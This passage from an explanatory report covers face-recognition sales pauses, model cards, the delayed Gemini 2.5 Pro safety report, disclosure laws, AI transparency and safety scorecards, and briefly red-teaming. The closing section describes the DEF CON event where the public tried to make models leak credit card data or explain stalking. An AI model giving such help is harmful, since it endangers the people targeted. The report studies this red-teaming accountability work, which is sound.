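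Smith would not extend the pledge to federal law enforcement, FedScoop reported in *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*. He said only that Microsoft would not let anyone use its technology in ways that put fundamental rights at risk. Even the narrower pledge led Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, to tweet that the government should bar Microsoft from federal contracts, and President Trump retweeted it.

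### Audits, protests or both

In *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, the digital-rights group Access Now attributed Amazon's decision to long pressure from civil society and investors, and called Buolamwini and Raji's research "instrumental" in revealing bias. "It took two years for Amazon to get to this point," an ACLU lawyer said in a statement (ACLU, 2020).

Those two years are also a reason to doubt that the audits were enough. Amazon responded to the ACLU's test and the re-audit with rebuttals and new versions of Rekognition, and kept selling it to police. No major new finding about Rekognition's accuracy appeared between the vote of 27 May and the announcement of 10 June. During that time, the protests grew, IBM left the market, and Democrats in Congress proposed a police reform bill. The bill would have limited federal use of face recognition and banned its use with police body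 cameras, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one year moratorium on police use*. Amazon mentioned only Congress, but the protests had made police reform urgent there. Amazon seems very unlikely to have paused sales that month without them.

The protests explain when the companies acted better than why they chose face recognition. Floyd's death did not involve the technology, and a company wanting to show support could have issued a statement or donated money. But critics had spent two years linking the software to racist policing, and their argument seems to have reached both IBM and Microsoft. Krishna called for audited bias tests, and Smith promised, according to FedScoop, not to provide the technology where it would lead to bias against minorities and women. Amazon's pause also resembled the researchers' 2019 demand to stop sales until there was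 a law, although Microsoft had long wanted legislation too.

Most likely, critics supplied the argument for ending police sales and the protests made it urgent. It is less certain how much of that argument came from the audits. The ACLU had released emails revealing the police sales before anyone measured Rekognition's errors, and the fear that police would track protesters did not depend on a high error rate. The protests might have forced a pause even if Rekognition had been equally accurate for everyone. If IBM had really been working on its exit for months, the protests probably affected its announcement more than its decision.

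Comparing sellers gives only weak evidence that naming a company in an audit matters. FedScoop counted three companies that had restricted sales, in an industry where about 150 had sent software to NIST for testing. All three had been named in the audits, but they were also large firms with many other products, so unlike a specialist, they could afford to lose police customers.

### What happened to the commitments

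Amazon's one-year pause was due to end in June 2021, and Congress had not passed a law. On 18 May, the company extended the pause indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021). The New York-based Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) claimed a victory for a campaign it had helped launch a week earlier. In its *Open Letter to Amazon*, the group also pointed out that "until further notice" was not a ban. The campaign may have helped, but Amazon had to decide by June anyway, and resuming sales without the law it had asked for would have been awkward.

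Investors kept asking Amazon for an independent study of Rekognition. Support reached 34.3 percent in 2021, according to *Rekognition*, a record kept by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment. The shareholders behind that proposal cited the ACLU's test and Rekognition's poorer results on Black women, so the evidence remained useful after the pause. In 2022, a face-recognition proposal won 40.7 percent, according to *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot*, published by ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors. Support fell to 37.5 percent in 2023.

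By then the investors were mainly asking who else could buy the product. ICCR objected that the pause did not cover other government bodies, particularly those of repressive foreign states. The 2023 proposal, recorded on a second page of PRI's *Rekognition*, cited a 2021 government survey that found 19 of 24 US agencies using face recognition. That figure covers all suppliers, so it does not show that any agency used Amazon's product.

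In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its tools for inferring gender, age and emotion, but not face matching. Police need matching to identify a suspect, so the limit on police sales still depended on the 2020 pledge.

None of the three companies is known to have formally reversed its 2020 announcement by 2026. However, Amazon can end its pause at any time, and Microsoft's pledge would lapse if Congress passed a suitable law. The wording also leaves room for other work with law enforcement. Amazon's promise about police use of Rekognition, for example, would not rule out the activities that shareholders described in a proposal written after October 2025, in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*. They pointed to databases that AWS hosts for the Department of Homeland Security and to how immigration authorities use them. They added that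 AWS was to host the department's new biometric system, and that Amazon's Ring doorbell business, which works with many police departments, had announced face recognition for its cameras.

PRI lists that proposal as omitted, so shareholders could not vote on it. According to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, investors protested before Amazon's annual meeting on 20 May 2026 that the company had left certain proposals off the ballot, and they held the board's nominating committee responsible.

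## Model cards: from a research proposal to an expected document

A model card is a short public document that describes what an AI model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed the format in October 2018. Two of the nine, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, also worked on the Gender Shades audits. A company using model cards would publish that kind of test result itself, before customers relied on the product. AI labs now release a card, or a longer system card, with most major models, and laws in California and the European Union require some of the same information.

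### The 2018 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) complained that AI developers had no standard way to report how well a model worked. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets showing how each part performs under different conditions. A hospital or police force choosing an AI model had nothing similar, and systematic errors came to light only after they had harmed people.

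The researchers wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people. They pointed to car safety, where testers introduced crash dummies with typical female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. They also wanted results for combinations of groups, and cited a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

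The paper proposed that each card be one or two pages long, with nine sections. It included a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer reports | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and what type it is | Neural network from Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Suitable uses, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos or adding cartoon smiles; not for judging emotions |
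| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect accuracy | Tested by age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
| Metrics | Which errors the developer measured | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested the model on | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | What the model learned from, or a summary if that is confidential | A separate part of CelebA |
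| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and precautions | All the faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No data on skin type; only two genders |

The quantitative section for the smile detector reports different kinds of error separately. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. Among men in general, it was also more likely to miss a real smile. Suppose 40 of 100 older men are smiling, and the detector labels 42 as smiling, 37 of them correctly. Five of its 42 "smiling" labels are wrong, or 12 percent, and it misses three of the 40 real smiles, or 7.5 percent. Its overall accuracy is 92 percent, but a customer could not work out either error rate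 from that figure alone.

The second sample card covered Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores online comments for "toxicity". The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already discovered. The fifth version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that the team might have caught the fault sooner if it had routinely published a card with each launch.

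Every author except Raji, who was at the University of Toronto, had a Google address, so the proposal was not outside criticism in the strict sense. But the paper cited Gender Shades as evidence of the problem and thanked Joy Buolamwini for her advice. It turned an outside finding into a routine that Google could adopt without admitting any particular fault.

The proposal also let developers keep their training data confidential and choose which groups to test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and they also recommended third-party audits.

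### From model cards to system cards

Google's cloud business published its first model cards in November 2019, for its face-detection and object-detection services. OpenAI added one to its text generator GPT-2 the same month and another to GPT-3 in September 2020. Both OpenAI cards cited the 2018 paper, which is unusually direct evidence that the proposal influenced a company whose staff had not written it.

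Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the paper's lead author, in February 2021. She joined Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models, and worked with colleagues there on a guidebook and a tool for writing model cards. The site displays each model's card as the front page of that model's entry.

OpenAI published a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and a much longer one for GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card usually covers both the model and the product built around it, including filters and other safeguards. The main subject of these documents also shifted from unequal error rates to dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic issued a model card for Claude 2 in July 2023 and has called its documents system cards since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, including the one for Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

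Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a model card in the second paragraph. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta under four different titles. Samadi judges such documents by whether an outside reader can trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Otherwise the reader gets a summary of the company's judgement and cannot fully check how the company reached it.

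Google and other leading labs committed to this practice in July 2023, when they told the White House that they would publish a report on safety tests, limitations and effects on fairness with every major public release more powerful than the existing models (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

### What developers put in their cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face by 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43 percent, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each developer had filled in.

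| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained a model, but only about one in six cards had a section on how well it worked or where it might fail. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because a keyword search would miss a limitation mentioned in passing elsewhere. Only 26.9 percent of the evaluation sections, or about 4 percent of all cards, gave performance results. Those results tended to be averages over a whole test set, with no separate figures for different groups.

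The gap was also growing. The share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell. The share with an environmental section rose too, mostly because model-building tools automatically insert an estimate of carbon emissions. These tools produced about 85 percent of the environmental sections.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers would gain from publishing cards, because customers could make better-informed choices. Liang and colleagues tested a version of this idea. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models they left alone, to account for anything affecting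 the whole site.

The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 percent, slightly less than the 2.4 percent rise for their comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 percent, while the comparison models showed no significant change. The researchers suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the three weeks after each upload included Thanksgiving, and the holiday would have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. With such small batches, the 29 percent rise may be due in large part to chance. The experiment therefore gives developers little reason to expect that a card will attract users.

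### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the model "experimental", but within days offered it to all of the hundreds of millions of people who used its free chatbot. Google also said the model beat its rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins", which made it the sort of release that the White House promise covered.

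Journalists soon asked for the safety report. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told *Fortune* that one was "forthcoming" and that the company had tested the model before release. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. According to a later article in *TIME*, she said Google would publish a card at the production launch. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn reported that there was still no card. Google had also not said whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined this one.

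The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, together with a "preview" version of the model. It was only six pages long by *Fortune*'s count and eight by TIME's, and an AI governance expert quoted in *Fortune* called it "meager". Google said that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". According to *Fortune*, Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that under this policy Google might no longer publish separate tests of versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

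On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. It reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), about eight pages covered severe risks, two covered other safety tests, and half a page covered external evaluations. Google now said that third parties had tested the model, but did not name them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, promised a technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available. A longer report followed in late June.

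PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, set out the sequence of events in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and called a protest for 30 June. Its volunteers also emailed members of parliament. On 29 August, it published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty UK parliamentarians signed the letter, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and three more have signed since.

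The letter accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises it made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. (TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both date the summit to February 2024.) The signatories demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say who outside the company tested each model and when.

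A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. However, the company had given the institute access only after the release on 25 March. It told TIME that the outside testers also included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Google may have kept part of its Seoul promise. The commitments called on companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did, and a late model card does not prove that the tests were late. The commitments also called on companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate". The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because companies had agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks. A lab could involve nobody, but it still had to say so, and Google left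 direct questions about the UK institute unanswered for months.

The criticism probably did more to improve the card than to speed up its release. Google published the first version with the preview release, which fits its explanation that experimental models came earlier in the process. It published a fuller version less than two weeks after critics had called the first one inadequate. The new version mentioned external testing, which they had complained was missing. Google did not credit the critics and may already have been preparing the longer document. The clearest result of the August campaign was that Google named some of its testers, though in a statement to a magazine.

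Other labs had also fallen behind. OpenAI published a report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing it in February 2025, and issued none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nolan described Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's first one. TIME reported in late August that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. However, xAI did issue its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that September. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had singled out Google because it was nearby, with DeepMind's headquarters in London.

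### Did later Gemini models have cards on the day?

Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, gives the date when the company published or last updated each card. If that date matches the model's release date, the card was available at release. A later date is inconclusive because Google may have replaced an earlier version.

| Model | Release | Date of card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | First version 16 April 2025 |
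| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected partners | 13 October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, to selected partners; 10 November, generally | Not on the list on 23 November 2026 |

Google published the first timely model card, for Deep Think, four weeks before the August letter, so the letter cannot explain it. The press criticism in the spring might have contributed, as might European law, which began to require documentation for new models on 2 August.

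Google also published more with Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) was meant to contain more essential information than earlier cards, and a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered severe risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The letter's third demand had been for Google to name its outside testers. A review in the newsletter thezvi welcomed the same-day documents but objected that Google still had not done so.

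The Gemini 4 releases are harder to judge. Google first gave Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Argon's model card is dated 13 October, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's precautions. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) has sections on independent external testing, both in general and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

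Access to Carbon was also limited at first. Google said it would use the first weeks to gather feedback and improve the safeguards, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. Google announced the general release on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). Thirteen days later, Carbon was still missing from the list of model cards, the obvious place for a customer to look. The list may have been out of date, or Google may have published safety information elsewhere.

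### Legal duties to publish

Bankston and PauseAI UK's director responded to the Gemini dispute by calling for enforceable rules. Three sets of rules now cover part of what labs promised.

| Rules | What companies must make public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | A summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where needed to deal with severe risks | Duties in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
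| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a model card. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. These developers must publish a new model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law names model cards and system cards as ways to meet these duties. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

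The law also makes it harder to excuse a missing card by calling a release experimental. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have argued that this exception covered its experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that argument would have been hard to defend for a model open to hundreds of millions of people. The argument would be more plausible for an early release to selected cybersecurity partners, although they too may be using the model for their own work.

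European rules direct more of the information to officials. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, while most technical documentation goes to regulators on request and to businesses building on the model. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on risks and safeguards for the most powerful models. The public gets at most a summary, and the company may remove sensitive material from it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, into line with the Act.

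New York's law will generally require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Mitchell and colleagues made separate error rates for different groups of people central to the model card, but neither state requires developers to publish them, nor does the AI Act for general-purpose models.

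## Public scorecards and rankings

Each lab decides what goes in its own model cards, which makes labs hard to compare. Scorecard publishers put the same questions to every company and release the results side by side. Two scorecards cover most of the leading AI labs. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has produced the AI Safety Index since late 2024. The Foundation Model Transparency Index led companies, especially smaller ones, to disclose a good deal of new information. There is much less evidence that either scorecard changed how a leading lab builds or tests its models.

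### How a scorecard works

The publishers start with a fixed list of indicators, each a question about a company's practices. One indicator in the transparency index was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid to people who prepared its training data. The publishers then collect evidence and give each company a draft score. The company can dispute the score or disclose more before the publishers release the final results. Repeating the exercise with the same questions shows whether companies have changed.

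The reply stage can change what companies publish, because an employee who favours openness can show managers which fact would earn a point. The published ranking gives customers and journalists something to cite. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers took part because customers had asked about transparency. It also cites an older scorecard, which ranked 26 large technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression in 2018. A researcher who read the scorecard's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 of the companies concluded that it had a clear influence.

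### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT-4, that can serve as the basis for many products. The index scores each company on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which the company discloses enough about its main model. About a third of the indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model. Another third cover the model itself, including its risks, and the rest cover its distribution and use. Two researchers score each indicator separately and discuss any disagreement.

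| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that submitted reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None; the researchers searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted | 41 | 95 |

### Why scores rose in 2024

For the second edition, the researchers kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts they had never published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The rest could come from information companies published after the first edition, a different mix of companies and models, or public facts the researchers missed in 2023.

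The companies gave the information to the index itself, which is unusually direct evidence that outsiders changed what they publish. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model during the process, and its score rose from 25 to 75. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that training its model had produced the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. OpenAI gained one point for clarifying that it could not reliably detect text written by GPT-4.

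Some of the gains were easy to make. Companies' average score on data labour rose from 17 to 50 percent, largely because more of them said they used no outside workers for it. The other 11 companies averaged only 36 percent. Access to training data, which could expose companies to copyright claims, became rarer.

Bommasani and colleagues also compared companies that had faced scrutiny before with companies that had not, as Raji and Buolamwini had done in the Gender Shades re-audit. In the re-audit, the companies named earlier did much better. In the transparency index, the eight returning companies scored only about one point higher than the six newcomers, which averaged 57.5. The request for a report in 2024 therefore seems to have mattered more than the publicity of 2023. The comparison is imperfect because companies that release their models for anyone to download tend to score higher,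 and a larger share of the newcomers had done so (three of six, compared with three of the eight returning companies).

### How much of the 2025 fall was real

The average score then fell by 17 points, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had replaced most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The index reworded, split or merged the rest, and made some of them harder. A company could previously earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

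The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored for the first time, averaged 21.5 points. The average for the nine companies that appeared in both editions fell from 55 to 49. Seven of them scored lower, while IBM and Writer improved substantially.

The method of collecting evidence had also changed for two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral. Neither submitted a report in 2025, so the researchers wrote reports for them from public sources. Companies that submitted their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. Secretive companies may be more likely to decline, but companies that take part can also supply facts that no outsider could find.

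Six companies appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

All six lost points in 2025, but their average stayed above its 2023 level despite the harder test. AI21 Labs and Amazon kept most of their gains. Meta and OpenAI went from the two highest scores in the group in 2023 to the two lowest in 2025.

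Specific disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the averages. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on and how much energy it used. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats that transparency "declined in 2025 after improving the previous year". That is true of most companies that can be compared, but the typical decline was much smaller than 17 points.

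These reversals also show why disclosure is hard to sustain. A company that publishes the energy used to train one model has to measure and publish it again for the next. By 2025, AI21 Labs had replaced Jurassic-2 with Jamba, and its figures for Jurassic-2 did not apply to the new model.

### Why large labs finish in the middle

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined in 2025, as did Apple and Nvidia. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

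Companies that declined to write a report were not all treated the same way. The researchers still scored Anthropic and xAI because of their importance, but left Microsoft out of the ranking. Anthropic did respond at length to its draft score, even though it declined to write a report. Across all 13 companies, replies to the drafts raised scores by an average of nearly ten points.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, between 31 and 46 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that large labs want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to seek a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Few people choose a chatbot for its documentation, but a bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, so it may ask about training data and safety tests.

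The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses but scored only 39, and a lack of commercial incentive does not explain why Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of these five labs in 2023. Competition and lawsuits may have made openness riskier since then. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help rivals work out its methods. Copyright cases give companies a reason not to disclose their training data. Companies are unlikely to set aside either concern for a few extra points on a scorecard.

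The index may have more influence through legislation. Wan and colleagues say policymakers incorporated the 2023 edition into the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act. They expect the Act's compulsory summaries of training data to raise future scores, and they matched their 2025 indicators to the official template for those summaries. If scores on training data rise, the law will probably be the main direct cause, and the index will have contributed at most by helping to shape the law.

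### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies on their safety practices as well as on what they disclose. The first edition covered six companies, and the fourth, published in July 2026, covered nine. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety", which means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

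The institute's staff collect company documents, news reports and results from other researchers' safety tests. They also send each company a 35-question survey and publish the answers. Seven outside experts then give each company a grade from A to F in the areas they know best. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six area grades to get an overall grade. Companies can add evidence through the survey, but the published method includes no way for them to contest a draft grade.

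| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 (A = 4.0) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

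A change of letter can exaggerate a small difference. A C+ requires 2.3 points, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. (The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, which fits this scale, although the accompanying text says C+.)

The two most recent editions are easier to compare than those of the transparency index, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both count towards the grade for current harms. They gave the experts more reasons to mark companies down, so they may partly explain a lower grade.

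### Changes credited to the safety index

The clearest success the institute has claimed is participation in its own survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it "a win for transparency" that five companies had taken part "for the first time". This probably means that no earlier survey had drawn as many as five responses, not that all five companies were new, since the institute later described xAI's absence in 2026 as its first since the index began. The 2026 survey also drew five responses, but the institute was then grading nine companies rather than eight.

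The survey seems to have made some companies more open, since they answered the institute's questions. But none of the four companies with the lowest grades answered in 2026, and xAI had stopped answering. Answering is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its grade slightly just by replying.

Evidence of changes beyond the survey is weaker. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. The institute lists this as progress but does not claim credit for it. It also notes that five labs published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The deadlines are the more likely cause because they applied to all these companies at about the same time and carried legal consequences.

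In its summary of the 2026 edition, the institute does not credit the index with changing how any company builds or tests its models. A high ranking did not stop the top four companies from weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

The Future of Life Institute's advice to individual companies could provide a better test. On its page for the 2026 edition, the institute recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each publish a full safety framework. If one of them did so before the next edition, without a new law requiring it, there would be stronger evidence that the index had played some part, especially if the company cited the recommendation.

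### Grading documents instead of conduct

A company can describe a safety practice well and carry it out badly. The transparency index measures only disclosure, so a company can earn a point for revealing what it pays workers even if the wages are low. The Future of Life Institute also tries to assess conduct, but admits it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. The same problem affects a third review, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, which looked at how 13 companies document their models' effects after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

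Defenders of transparency scores reply that outsiders need information before they can challenge what a company does. A journalist who knows what a lab pays its data workers can ask whether the pay is fair. The safety index also includes some evidence that companies don't control, such as independent safety tests, lawsuits and reported incidents. xAI received an F for current harms partly because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

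Among the eight companies that appear in both indexes, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the top three in each. Both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish, so a careful lab that published little would score badly, although companies that disclose more may also be more careful.

### How much depends on the reviewers

The Future of Life Institute lets its experts decide how much each indicator counts. Suppose a company has excellent internal testing, worth an A, and no outside testing, worth an F. An expert who counts internal testing for two-thirds of the grade would give the company 2.67 points, or a C+. One who counts it for a third would give 1.33, or a D+. Either choice is defensible. Readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

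The Future of Life Institute argues that discretion lets experts emphasise what matters most. The transparency index instead gives every indicator one point, and its two scorers agreed on 89 percent of their initial decisions in 2025. The drawback is that publishing the terms of use, which all 13 companies did, counts as much as reporting how a company tested for risks before release, which only four did. The institute could keep its experts' discretion and still publish the range of their grades in each area without naming them.

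The institute also has a stake in the results. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute lists the statement among its own projects. A company could reject it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its safety work. The indicator is one of 37, so it probably has little effect on a grade, but it gives low-scoring companies an easy reason to dismiss the ranking.

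### Disclosing whatever earns points

Once companies know the questions, they can tailor their answers to them. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies often satisfied the least demanding indicators on a topic but not the others. In 2024, 12 of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only four earned a point for evaluating the potential for intentional harm. Each company also chose which model to submit, and the researchers could not confirm that it was the company's most important one.

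A company that writes its answers to score well on the index still has to publish useful facts if the indicators require them. IBM, which scored 95 points in 2025, clearly wrote with the index in mind, since almost all of its answers copied the format of examples that the researchers had supplied. But they included facts that few other companies would reveal. IBM estimated that one of its Granite models had cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. It was also the only company to disclose the sources of its licensed training data, and it gave outsiders access to the data itself.

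## Red-teaming promises and how far they were kept

Scorecards rely mostly on what companies publish about themselves, whereas red-teamers test the product. They try to make a model behave badly, for example by helping with a crime, so that the company can correct the model's faults before others exploit them. In 2023 and 2024, leading labs promised governments that outsiders would do some of this work. By the end of 2024, only eight of the 16 companies that had made the promise to the White House had published good evidence of outside red-teaming. Only two had shown that they tested for every kind of risk the promise covered.

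Labs first brought in outsiders by invitation. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to OpenAI's technical report. Invited testers can find serious faults, but the company selects and often pays them, so their work is not a third-party audit in the strict sense.

### The DEF CON event

In August 2023, 2,244 members of the public tried to break eight language models over two and a half days at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly assigned model. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the challenges included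 finding credit card information and learning how to stalk someone.

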